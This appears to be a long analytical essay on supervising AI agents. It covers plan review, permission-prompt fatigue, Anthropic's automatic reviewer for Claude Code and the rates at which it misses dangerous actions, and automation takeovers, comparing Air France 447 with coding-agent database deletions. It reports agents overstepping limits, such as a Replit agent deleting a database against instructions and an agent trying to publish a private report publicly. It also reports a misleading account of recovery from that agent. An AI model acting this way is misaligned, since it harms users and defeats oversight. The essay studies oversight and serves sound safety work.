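The Japan task failed for a different reason. Its plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and reviewers could not have seen this in the plan. Across all the tasks, 235 of 717 runs with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result, nearly always because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

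One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". A neat plan is weak evidence that a language model is competent, because the model can write an orderly list of steps whether or not it can carry them out. Leaving the plans unchanged would be reasonable with agents whose neat plans usually indicate competence.

### Magentic-UI

Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a research prototype for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files, removes some of these restrictions. The user can edit the plan directly or by sending a message, and must accept it before the agent starts work. The user can also interrupt at any time and take over the browser. If the agent decides that the plan no longer works, it writes a new one for the user to approve.

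The system also asks the user to approve certain actions. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a second language model determines whether to ask the user.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that can require browsing, reading files and writing code. Another language model played the user. The agent answered 30.3% of the questions correctly when working alone, 42.6% with a simulated user based on a stronger model, and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question. It asked the first simulated user for help in only 4.3% of tasks and the second in only 10%.

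This seemingly large benefit for little effort is weak evidence about plan review, because the simulated users also helped during the work and answered the question themselves if the agent gave no answer. The user with the solution plans did so in 18% of tasks. If all those answers were correct, they could account for most of the 21.6-point improvement. A language model also reads every plan it receives, which a busy person may not do. The experiment does show that an agent can make good use of help from someone who knows how to solve the problem.

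The plans were short. On three of the four benchmarks, half the plans had no more than two steps. On one of these benchmarks, a typical successful run lasted nearly two minutes, with an event about every five seconds, so a two-step plan might represent about 20 events.

Twelve people then used Magentic-UI on three tasks at once. They liked editing plans, mainly to add their own preferences, but many changed their minds while the agent worked. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) counted the errors in what appear to be the same sessions. Among the attempts that finished, people and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium tickets with annual passes.

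In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent did not scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible. In six of the aquarium comparisons, it could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none reached the correct answer.

The agent's assumptions also depended on page layout. It consistently treated the family as Washington residents on a children's museum's page, which listed all the prices together, and as non-residents on the aquarium's page, where residents had to tick a box. A supervisor could hardly have predicted this without seeing both pages.

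### A three-step plan for the aquarium

Suppose a parent asks an agent whether to buy an annual pass for two adults and two children, aged five and two, who will visit four times. The agent proposes this plan:

1. Find the prices on the aquarium's official website.
2. Work out the cost of four visits for the family.
3. Buy the annual pass if it costs less.

The second step is ambiguous because tickets cost more at weekends. In this invented example, a visit costs the family $95 on a weekday and $120 at a weekend, and the pass costs $400. The agent would buy the pass for four weekend visits, which cost $480, but not for four weekday visits, which cost $380.

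| Question | What the plan shows | When the parent can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Will the agent use a reliable source? | The official website | Before the work starts |
| Does it have permission to buy something? | Yes, the pass | Before the work starts |
| Which day's prices will it use? | Nothing | Beforehand if she knows that prices vary, otherwise when it opens the price page |
| Will it claim a residents' discount? | Nothing | When it reaches the box |
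| What will it do if a price is missing? | Nothing | When the search fails, if it tells her |

If the family can visit only at weekends and the agent uses weekday prices, they lose $80. A guard on payments would not help, because the agent never tries to pay. Guards that catch harmful actions do not prevent the harm done when an agent wrongly leaves an action out.

The parent could add two sentences to the plan: "Use weekend prices. Ask me if you have to guess." The first works only because she has foreseen the problem. The second also covers problems she hasn't foreseen, but it depends on the agent recognising when it is guessing. Arranging feedback in this way is probably one of the best uses of a plan review.

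### Finding errors after the work is done

If a supervisor can't foresee an error, she may still find it in the agent's record of its work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarising such records with 12 people. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the process seemed reasonable. A flowchart looks much like a plan and seems to mislead people in the same way.

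The researchers then combined the best features in a new interface and tested it with 12 other people. Participants found errors faster with it but judged only slightly more answers correctly, 37 of 48 compared with 35 of 48 using the ordinary record. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary record. The sample is too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but a row of green ticks could plausibly reassure people more than it helps them judge the answers.

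In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a defect that passed the available checks, or code with a defect that failed them. People readily noticed failed checks, but they often missed the defects that passed while remaining confident in the code, because they ran only general checks or misread the evidence. Feedback control therefore depends on a test that would fail if the agent made a particular mistake. A supervisor can ask for such tests when she reviews the plan.

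None of these experiments asked people to predict an agent's next action. Researchers could test this fairly easily by pausing a run at several points, asking participants what the agent will do next, and comparing the answers of those who have read the plan with the answers of those who have seen only the request.

### What plan review leaves to feedback

Plan review works best for things the supervisor already knows, such as the goal, the files or websites the agent may use, and the most it may spend. She can set these without predicting the agent's behaviour in detail. In the extended control model, they belong to the targeting layer and the planning part of the monitoring layer. This mapping is an interpretation, but it helps explain the results, because the wrong itineraries, missed sections and guessed prices arose on the regulating layer, as the agent carried out its plan.

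Agents also change their plans, so approval of the original plan may not cover what they end up doing. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans with actions in 2,646 coding sessions from Baumann and colleagues' collection. On average, the agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. This figure is rough. The researchers sorted actions into only six types, so editing the wrong file would still count as following a plan to edit. On the other hand, about a fifth of the planned steps that their language model extracted were not in the agent's text.

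Sessions that departed further from the plan were no more likely to need later corrections to the agent's code. An agent that finds a better approach while reading a file should change its plan, and Klein and colleagues had argued that joint plans must remain tentative. Stopping the agent at every departure would waste the supervisor's time.

She can't rely on the agent's final report to reveal the important changes either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that these reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. In their study, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan compared with the actions. Part of this pattern follows from their measure, since a report cannot match the plan better than the actions if the actions include every planned step in order. But even without this pattern, such short reports would be a poor guide to changes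 of plan.

Limits that the program enforces, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted websites, still apply when the plan changes. For other changes, Magentic-UI asks the user to approve the new plan. Some participants found this excessive when they had requested the change themselves, and some wanted the changes shown more clearly. A more selective system could highlight all changes but ask for approval only for those that affected the goal, the cost or something the agent could not undo. The agent could then read files in a different order without asking, but would need approval before replacing a missing price with a guess.

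## An experiment on approving agent actions: efficiency against thoroughness

After approving a plan, a supervisor may still have to approve the agent's individual actions. Each permission prompt takes only a few seconds to read, but a long session can produce a hundred or more, mostly for harmless commands, and many people eventually approve them without reading. Under Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, such shortcuts are a normal part of work. Anthropic has tested how often people approve a clearly dangerous command.

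### Why people skip checks

Hollnagel set out the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) in his 2009 book, *The ETTO Principle*. People divide limited time and effort between preparing an action and carrying it out. They need some efficiency and some thoroughness, but cannot maximise both at once. According to *Push and Pull* (2009), a review of the book in AeroSafety World, people become less thorough when the demand for output is high and less efficient when the demand for safety is high.

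People seldom calculate this trade-off. They rely on rules of thumb, such as "it looks fine" or "someone else will check it later", which save time and are usually right. In *The ETTO Principle* (2013), a set of slides named after the book, Hollnagel compares two ways of giving an instruction to an aircraft approaching Frankfurt. The standard wording takes about 4.7 seconds and an informal version about 3. At 14 messages per arrival and 50 arrivals an hour, saving one second per message frees more than 11 minutes of radio time every hour. Following every rule to the letter slows work down so much that some employees do it as a mild form of strike.

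The slides also describe a man who lost his thumb while pushing a board past a circular saw with his fingers. He had been told to use a push stick but had ignored this instruction about 20 times a day for three months, or more than 1,500 times, without injury. The day before the accident, he could have cited those boards as evidence that his method worked, but afterwards the same habit looked like negligence. Hollnagel complains that people demand thoroughness only once they know that it was wrong to be efficient.

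This is a good argument against judging people by outcomes, but it doesn't show that every shortcut is sensible. If using the stick took three extra seconds, skipping it saved the man about 75 minutes over three months, which wasn't worth the risk to his hand even before the accident.

Permission prompts encourage shortcuts because they interrupt. Hollnagel distinguishes information that people look for when they are ready from information that arrives whether they are ready or not. When interruptions are frequent, people typically respond efficiently rather than thoroughly, to avoid losing control of their other work. Telling them to concentrate is unlikely to help much, because extra care takes time away from something else. Surfing Complexity's *Caveat promptor* (2025) makes this point about leaders who tell engineers to be more careful after a major software failure.

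### Could the principle be wrong?

One objection is that the principle fits any outcome. A developer who approves a harmful command was too efficient, one who catches it was thorough, and one who catches it but misses her deadline was too thorough. Hollnagel also wrote that making such a trade-off is "never wrong in itself", which makes it even harder to say what would count against the principle.

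In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2022) makes a related criticism of Safety-II, Hollnagel's broader programme of studying why work usually goes well. Cooper argues that no peer-reviewed evidence shows that Safety-II or related approaches improve occupational safety. This does not refute the trade-off, which describes how people work, not how to prevent accidents, but a description should also make predictions that could fail.

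To test the principle, researchers would have to measure how much people check separately from the results of their checking. They could vary the number of prompts, the deadline and the penalty for a mistake, then record how long people look at each prompt and whether they open the files named in it. The principle predicts that people will check less when there are more prompts or the deadline is tighter, and more when the penalty is larger. If the amount of checking stayed the same, the principle would be wrong about permission prompts.

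In *Now Check Your Input*, Gould, Cox and colleagues made people who were entering data wait before they could confirm it. A brief wait led to more checking, but longer waits encouraged people to switch to another task. The trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness explains both results fairly well, since checking takes no extra time during a short wait and a long wait is enough time to do something else. However, a short pause might also work by interrupting a habit, so the experiment is only modest support for the principle.

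### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In its August 2026 article on Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic reported an experiment to test whether the mode's automatic reviewer was at least as safe as the way people normally handle prompts.

A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

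The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
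| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the person and the reviewer, the two would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone.

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but these testers caught 15% of the commands the reviewer caught and only 5% of those it missed. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses, but they caught six. The commands the reviewer missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

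The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests as they see more of them. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early.

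The size of the decline is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late decisions being compared come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, hasty testers may have been more likely to reach their 50th prompt before the dangerous command appeared, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

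A more serious limitation is that the testers were not working on their own projects. A mistake could not delete their files or embarrass them in front of a customer, so they had little reason to slow down. By Hollnagel's principle, developers with more to lose should check more. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that prompts can fail badly, but it is a weak estimate of how often a developer would approve the same command at work.

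Anthropic was also testing its own product while preparing to make it the default. The article doesn't report how many safe commands the reviewer blocked in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, offers some reassurance because it reports an evaluation in which the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions.

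The August article also reported that none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. An outside company commissioned by Anthropic ran those tests. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security that year, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. The approval experiment would also benefit from independent confirmation, and another group could repeat it fairly cheaply.

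### What a careful expert could add

The table describes only these testers. An expert who caught half of the reviewer's 116 misses would raise the pair's total to 995 dangerous commands caught, or 94.5%, and halve the number that got through.

An expert might manage this by knowing things the reviewer doesn't. For example, a command to empty a database called "test" looks harmless, but the developer who runs the system may remember that a colleague moved real customer records there last week. The testers had no such history with their environment, so the experiment was very unlikely to detect this advantage.

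Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that skill helps, although they studied finished code rather than permission prompts. Beginners corrected 17% of the defects that passed the available checks, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

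Even the advanced programmers missed 43% of the hidden defects. Thoroughness also took time. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Few developers can spend nearly 11 minutes on each of a hundred prompts.

Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. These samples are small, but experts may have the same problem, because an agent that usually behaves well gives them few reminders to be careful.

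### Approval fatigue among working developers

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its August article. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe. To measure attention, researchers have to know which commands people should have rejected, as they did in the experiment.

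Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The types included running destructive commands and reading passwords or other sensitive files. Of the developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review.

Developers who carefully read most or all of an agent's code hardly differed from the others (61% compared with 67%), and the gap could easily be chance. They may be counting on their later code review to catch anything serious. That is reasonable for a badly written function, but a leaked password or a deleted folder may leave no trace in the code.

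Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem or concern. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Some of the difference may arise because people who know about the risks are more willing to admit to shortcuts.

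However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without careful review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but people who read diffs may simply be more careful in general.

Some users avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the command, and a few reports had both problems. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, which the user can't learn by reading the prompt more carefully.

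These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely report a prompt that worked. They do suggest that a tool that asks too often can make its users less safe, if they respond by turning the questions off. Software that offers to remember a decision may also make permanent a choice the user made when tired. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permissions. They recommend that tools not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

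### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. Plan review may well attract more attention, since it happens less often and at a natural pause, but the figures also have simpler explanations.

A user may reject a plan because of any one of the many decisions it contains. Suppose a plan contains 16 decisions, and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Real decisions are not independent, and 16 is chosen to fit, but the example shows that people could reject far more plans without examining any single decision more closely.

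People also have more preferences about plans than about individual actions. A developer may have no opinion about the command that lists the files in a folder, but a strong one about which payment service to use, and can reject a plan over that choice without finding a mistake in it. In the Magentic-UI study, people edited plans mainly to add their own preferences. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could hardly tell good plans from bad ones, which is another reason not to treat the 39% as a measure of how well people detect errors.

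Researchers could separate these explanations by planting the same mistake in a plan and in a single command. Half the participants would see a plan that deletes the only backup before moving a database, and the other half would see the deletion later, as a single command. They would also include sound plans and safe commands to check that participants were not just rejecting more of everything.

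Reviewing plans may be a good use of people's time even if they are no better at finding errors there. An automatic reviewer can recognise a dangerous deletion, but it can't identify the developer's preferred payment service unless she has stated it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users specify whether a rejection applies to one action or to a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a file with one command might reasonably try another.

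### How often the automatic reviewer is wrong

The reviewer's miss rate depends heavily on what people test it with. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent evaluation, using tasks whose scope or risk they had deliberately left unclear. The other results here are from Anthropic's March and August articles, including a test with attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed:

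| Test material | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after Anthropic improved the reviewer | 7% |
| Commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent went too far | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The 52 real cases are perhaps the most informative, because the agents really attempted these actions. But the 17% miss rate reflects only nine misses, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from Anthropic employees' sessions in which someone had refused the action or it was discovered later. Because people had already caught some of these actions, the sample is less suitable for comparing the reviewer with people.

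In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user could have said immediately whether they had agreed. An attentive user might therefore help much more in these cases than the testers did in the experiment, since the testers had no real intentions at stake.

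Ji and colleagues attribute the 81% to a different kind of workload and do not think it contradicts the 17%. Part of the 81% arose because the reviewer does not examine every type of action. Among the actions it did examine, it still missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since the April test, so these figures may be out of date, but they are still a good reason to state clearly which files or systems a task covers.

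Better information could also help. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compared approval systems on pairs of tasks, one dangerous and one safe, that differed only in code the approver did not normally see. To stop many of the dangerous commands, an approver that relied on the text alone also had to block 62% of the safe ones. When it was given a report of what each command did, it blocked 84% of the dangerous commands and only 1% of the safe ones.

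The researchers built this system themselves, and their version of Claude Code's reviewer used a substitute model, so the study doesn't measure Anthropic's product. But the problem would also affect people, who can't tell a safe command from a dangerous one if the two look identical in the prompt, however carefully they read it.

Anthropic does not claim that its reviewer can replace careful experts. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The August article still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This position is consistent with the experiment, in which the reviewer did better than inattentive approval but was not compared with experts working on systems they knew.

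### Supervising the reviewer

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November auto mode was the default starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Many users will therefore approve individual actions only when something goes wrong or when they choose to.

In the extended control model, this moves the person off the regulating layer. The person still sets goals and limits on the targeting layer and compares the work with the plan on the monitoring layer, but must now also check whether the reviewer is working. In *Human factors in control*, Hollnagel (2023) lists monitoring the automation as an extra task that promoters of automation tend to overlook. He also warns that if automation both detects and corrects problems, people lose information about what the system is doing and therefore lose control of it.

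In an example from Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this and asked the user what to do. In many other cases, the agent finds a safer route on its own after a block and carries on. If that had happened here, the user might never have learned that the agent had treated a public site as a substitute for a private one, and might have given it the same freedom next time. A short list of blocked actions at the end of each session would give users this information without interrupting them.

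Such a list can reveal unnecessary blocks, but not the dangerous actions that the reviewer allowed. Spot checks are a poor way to find these. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer misses 11% of those. It would allow about one dangerous action in every 9,000 actions, and a person who read 100 actions a day would find one roughly every three months. A company could find such misses much faster by showing the reviewer known dangerous commands without running them, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

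Adding a reviewer may also make users less careful. "Someone else will check it" is one of the rules of thumb Hollnagel describes, and people have more reason to rely on it when the other checker is good. Users might give the agent broader access or write vaguer instructions, which would offset some of the reviewer's benefit.

Anthropic has some evidence that this doesn't cancel the benefit. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also relied on a language model to judge harm and excluded unflagged sessions.

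People don't necessarily supervise agents better at the higher layers. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yan asked 113 people to supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some had an automated reviewer, and others wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The policies stopped fewer actions that exceeded the agent's authority than either alternative. To write a good policy, people have to predict what an agent might do, which is also what makes reviewing a plan difficult.

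A sensible compromise is to let the automatic reviewer handle routine actions and keep a person's approval for the few that are damaging and hard to undo. Hollnagel similarly suggested insisting on thoroughness at critical transitions between parts of a system. For a coding agent, one such transition is when its changes reach the live product. A developer who has five minutes to approve 100 prompts can spend three seconds on each. If there are only three prompts, she has 100 seconds for each, enough to open the file and see what the command would delete.

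## Air France 447 and a deleted database: taking back control

A supervisor who leaves routine actions to automation may go weeks without doing the work herself, then have to take over in the middle of a failure. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes such takeovers harder. She wrote mainly about process plants, where computers ran normal operations and people stepped in when conditions became abnormal. She found it ironic that designers who distrust the operator still leave the operator all the tasks they could not automate.

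### Why taking over is hard

Manual skills fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who have only watched the automation may become inexperienced again. Their clumsy corrections disturb the process, and they can't easily tell whether the system is faulty or they have misjudged an action. Yet people usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

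Operators also need to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over immediately must act on very little information.

Watching the automation closely is not a practical solution. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates the related point that unskilled supervisors would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

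Bainbridge argues from earlier research and did not test takeovers herself. Some of the studies she cites also show automation helping. In one, pilots in an emergency reported planning more when the autopilot was on, probably because they didn't have to steer. A crew that loses the autopilot in an emergency may therefore have less time to think as well as more flying to do.

### Four minutes over the Atlantic

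Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French accident investigation authority, describes what happened in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. He had implicitly left the less experienced copilot, who was also the pilot flying, in charge. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

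The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep and the wings lose lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

The aircraft was still flying normally when the autopilot disconnected. In the new control mode, it needed small corrections to keep the wings level, but it would have almost held its altitude without any nose-up or nose-down input. The flying pilot moved his stick rapidly from side to side, almost to its limits, and pulled it back. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed.

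| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The flying pilot takes the controls |
| 5 | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 13 to 20 | He reads out warning messages in a disorganised way |
| 31 | The left speed display becomes valid again, at 223 knots |
| 45 | He starts calling the captain |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds, while the flying pilot selects full thrust and raises the nose |
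| About 61 | The three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
| 97 | The captain returns |
| About 100 | The stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The original fault lasted about a minute, so the crew had consistent speed readings before the captain came back. By then the aircraft was close to its highest point, about 38,000 feet, and was flying too slowly to stay there.

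BEA's account implies that the crew had roughly a minute and a half at most to recover, with their chances shrinking throughout, though it gives no exact deadline. Just before the long stall warning, the angle of attack was still slightly under 5 degrees. Nine seconds into the warning, the crew could have recovered only by lowering the nose and descending. About a minute later, the angle of attack was around 40 degrees, and only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation might have regained control.

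### Why the stall warning did not help

Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, and the first brief stall warning may have seemed false. The pilot flying may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he later said, "I have the impression we have speed." The flight director's guidance had disappeared and come back, and now indicated a climb.

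The stall warning then became misleading. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack measurements as invalid and turned the warning off. When the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning came back, which made lowering the nose look like a mistake. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced the warning again.

### The control layers on flight 447

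This paragraph interprets BEA's findings through the extended control model, which BEA did not use. The flying pilot was absorbed in the tracking layer, trying to keep the wings level. Someone also had to work on the monitoring layer, comparing the aircraft's height, attitude, thrust and speed with a plan for staying in the air.

The other copilot tried to do this. He noticed the climb and told the flying pilot several times to descend, which BEA considered good enough for the short term. But he didn't specify an altitude to hold or a nose angle to aim for. In the model's terms, the regulating layer never gave the tracking layer a clear target. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

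The other copilot then went back to looking for the fault. He switched the source of the flying pilot's speed reading just as the original source was about to recover, which prolonged the false reading. He then concentrated on getting the captain back. The captain arrived in much the position Bainbridge had described, with alarms sounding and no knowledge of the previous minute and a half. He needed to ask what had happened but had hardly any time to do so.

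So nobody rebuilt an accurate picture on the upper layers, although two people tried. BEA, which didn't use the model, similarly concluded that the failure to understand the situation and the breakdown of teamwork made each other worse. It also wrote that crews without a plan become "reactive or even random", which closely resembles the opportunistic and scrambled control modes.

The accident supports Bainbridge's argument about knowledge of the current state better than her argument about fading skill, because the copilots seem to have lacked the skill from the beginning. Neither had been trained to fly manually or handle unreliable speed readings at high altitude. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, when they knew a stall was coming.

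Automation does not fully explain the accident either. Other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had also skipped the emergency manoeuvre and often doubted the stall warning, yet none of the known cases had led to a serious departure from the flight path. Flight 447 was unusual because the pilot flying kept pulling back on the stick. BEA lists several possible reasons for this without choosing one.

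### How a coding agent deleted a course database

Alexey Grigorev describes a much slower failure in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases. A state file lists the resources Terraform manages. Grigorev decided to run the new site within the same setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep them separate, but he overruled it.

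He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform found no record of any existing resources and began creating everything again. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, adds that the agent planned about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He was running it without permission prompts, so it started before he had finished thinking about the number. By the time he stopped it, it had created some duplicates.

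Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, leave the live system alone and show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, where it replaced the new state file without Grigorev noticing.

The agent then proposed Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes everything listed in the state file, because it would be simpler than removing the duplicates one by one. This would have been fairly safe with the new state file, which listed only the duplicates. But the command ran with the old file and deleted the course platform, including its database of two and a half years of student work.

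Fortune (2026) attributed the root cause to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing file started the trouble, but the deletion happened because the file came back halfway through the cleanup. An instruction that had been safe a few minutes earlier became disastrous without any change in its wording.

Grigorev's accounts differ slightly on his own role. In his article he says he didn't stop the command, while in the interview he recalls thinking, "Let's nuke it." In both, he says he believed the command would delete only the duplicates.

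### What the agents reported and what people recovered

Grigorev discovered the loss when the course website stopped loading. The agent confirmed that it had deleted the database. Grigorev was not worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 am, but those backups had disappeared with the database. AWS's event log still recorded the latest backup, but he could not open it.

Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS replied in about 40 minutes. Its staff found a copy of the database that he could not see and restored the data from it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. He had not known that AWS kept such copies, so he was lucky to recover the data.

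The agent reported the deletion accurately, and neither account mentions it making any claim about recovery. In an earlier case, an agent made an incorrect claim about recovery. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he said the agent deleted a database although he had told it not to change any code without permission.

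Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier version, would not work. He recovered the data manually anyway. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin could have learned more from the documentation than from the agent, but a person who has just lost a database is likely to ask the agent they are already using.

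### A cockpit and a cloud console

| | Air France 447 | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | About a minute and a half at most to recover | Hours of lost service, with little further damage while Grigorev investigated |
| Reversibility | None after the crash | AWS restored a hidden copy |
| Knowledge of the state | False readings, conflicting alarms and a captain who had missed the start | A replaced state file, then a console that did not show the surviving copy |
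| Practice at the lower layer | No manual flying practice at high altitude | Extensive, since Grigorev teaches Terraform |

The greatest difference between the two cases was time. Like the pilots, Grigorev misunderstood the state of his system and acted on that misunderstanding, but afterwards he had time to open the console, ask for help and wait. He then used his skill to rebuild the rest of the platform fairly quickly while AWS looked for the data.

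But his skill had not prevented the deletion. He told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked that file into the folder and run the command. This is evidence that knowing the current state matters, since he understood the command but did not know what it would act on. He also thinks he is still overconfident about Terraform, so his expertise may have made him quicker to agree.

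The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pilots, because people write articles about databases they recover, and companies that lose everything may say less. AWS also might not have kept a copy, and then the older courses' data would have been lost for good.

### What a takeover needs

Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically when this is simple and cheap. A process that can't be shut down, such as a flight, has to be stabilised instead, and practised responses can give the operator time. On flight 447, the nearest thing to a pause would have been to hold a sensible nose angle and thrust, which was the aim of the procedure for unreliable speed readings.

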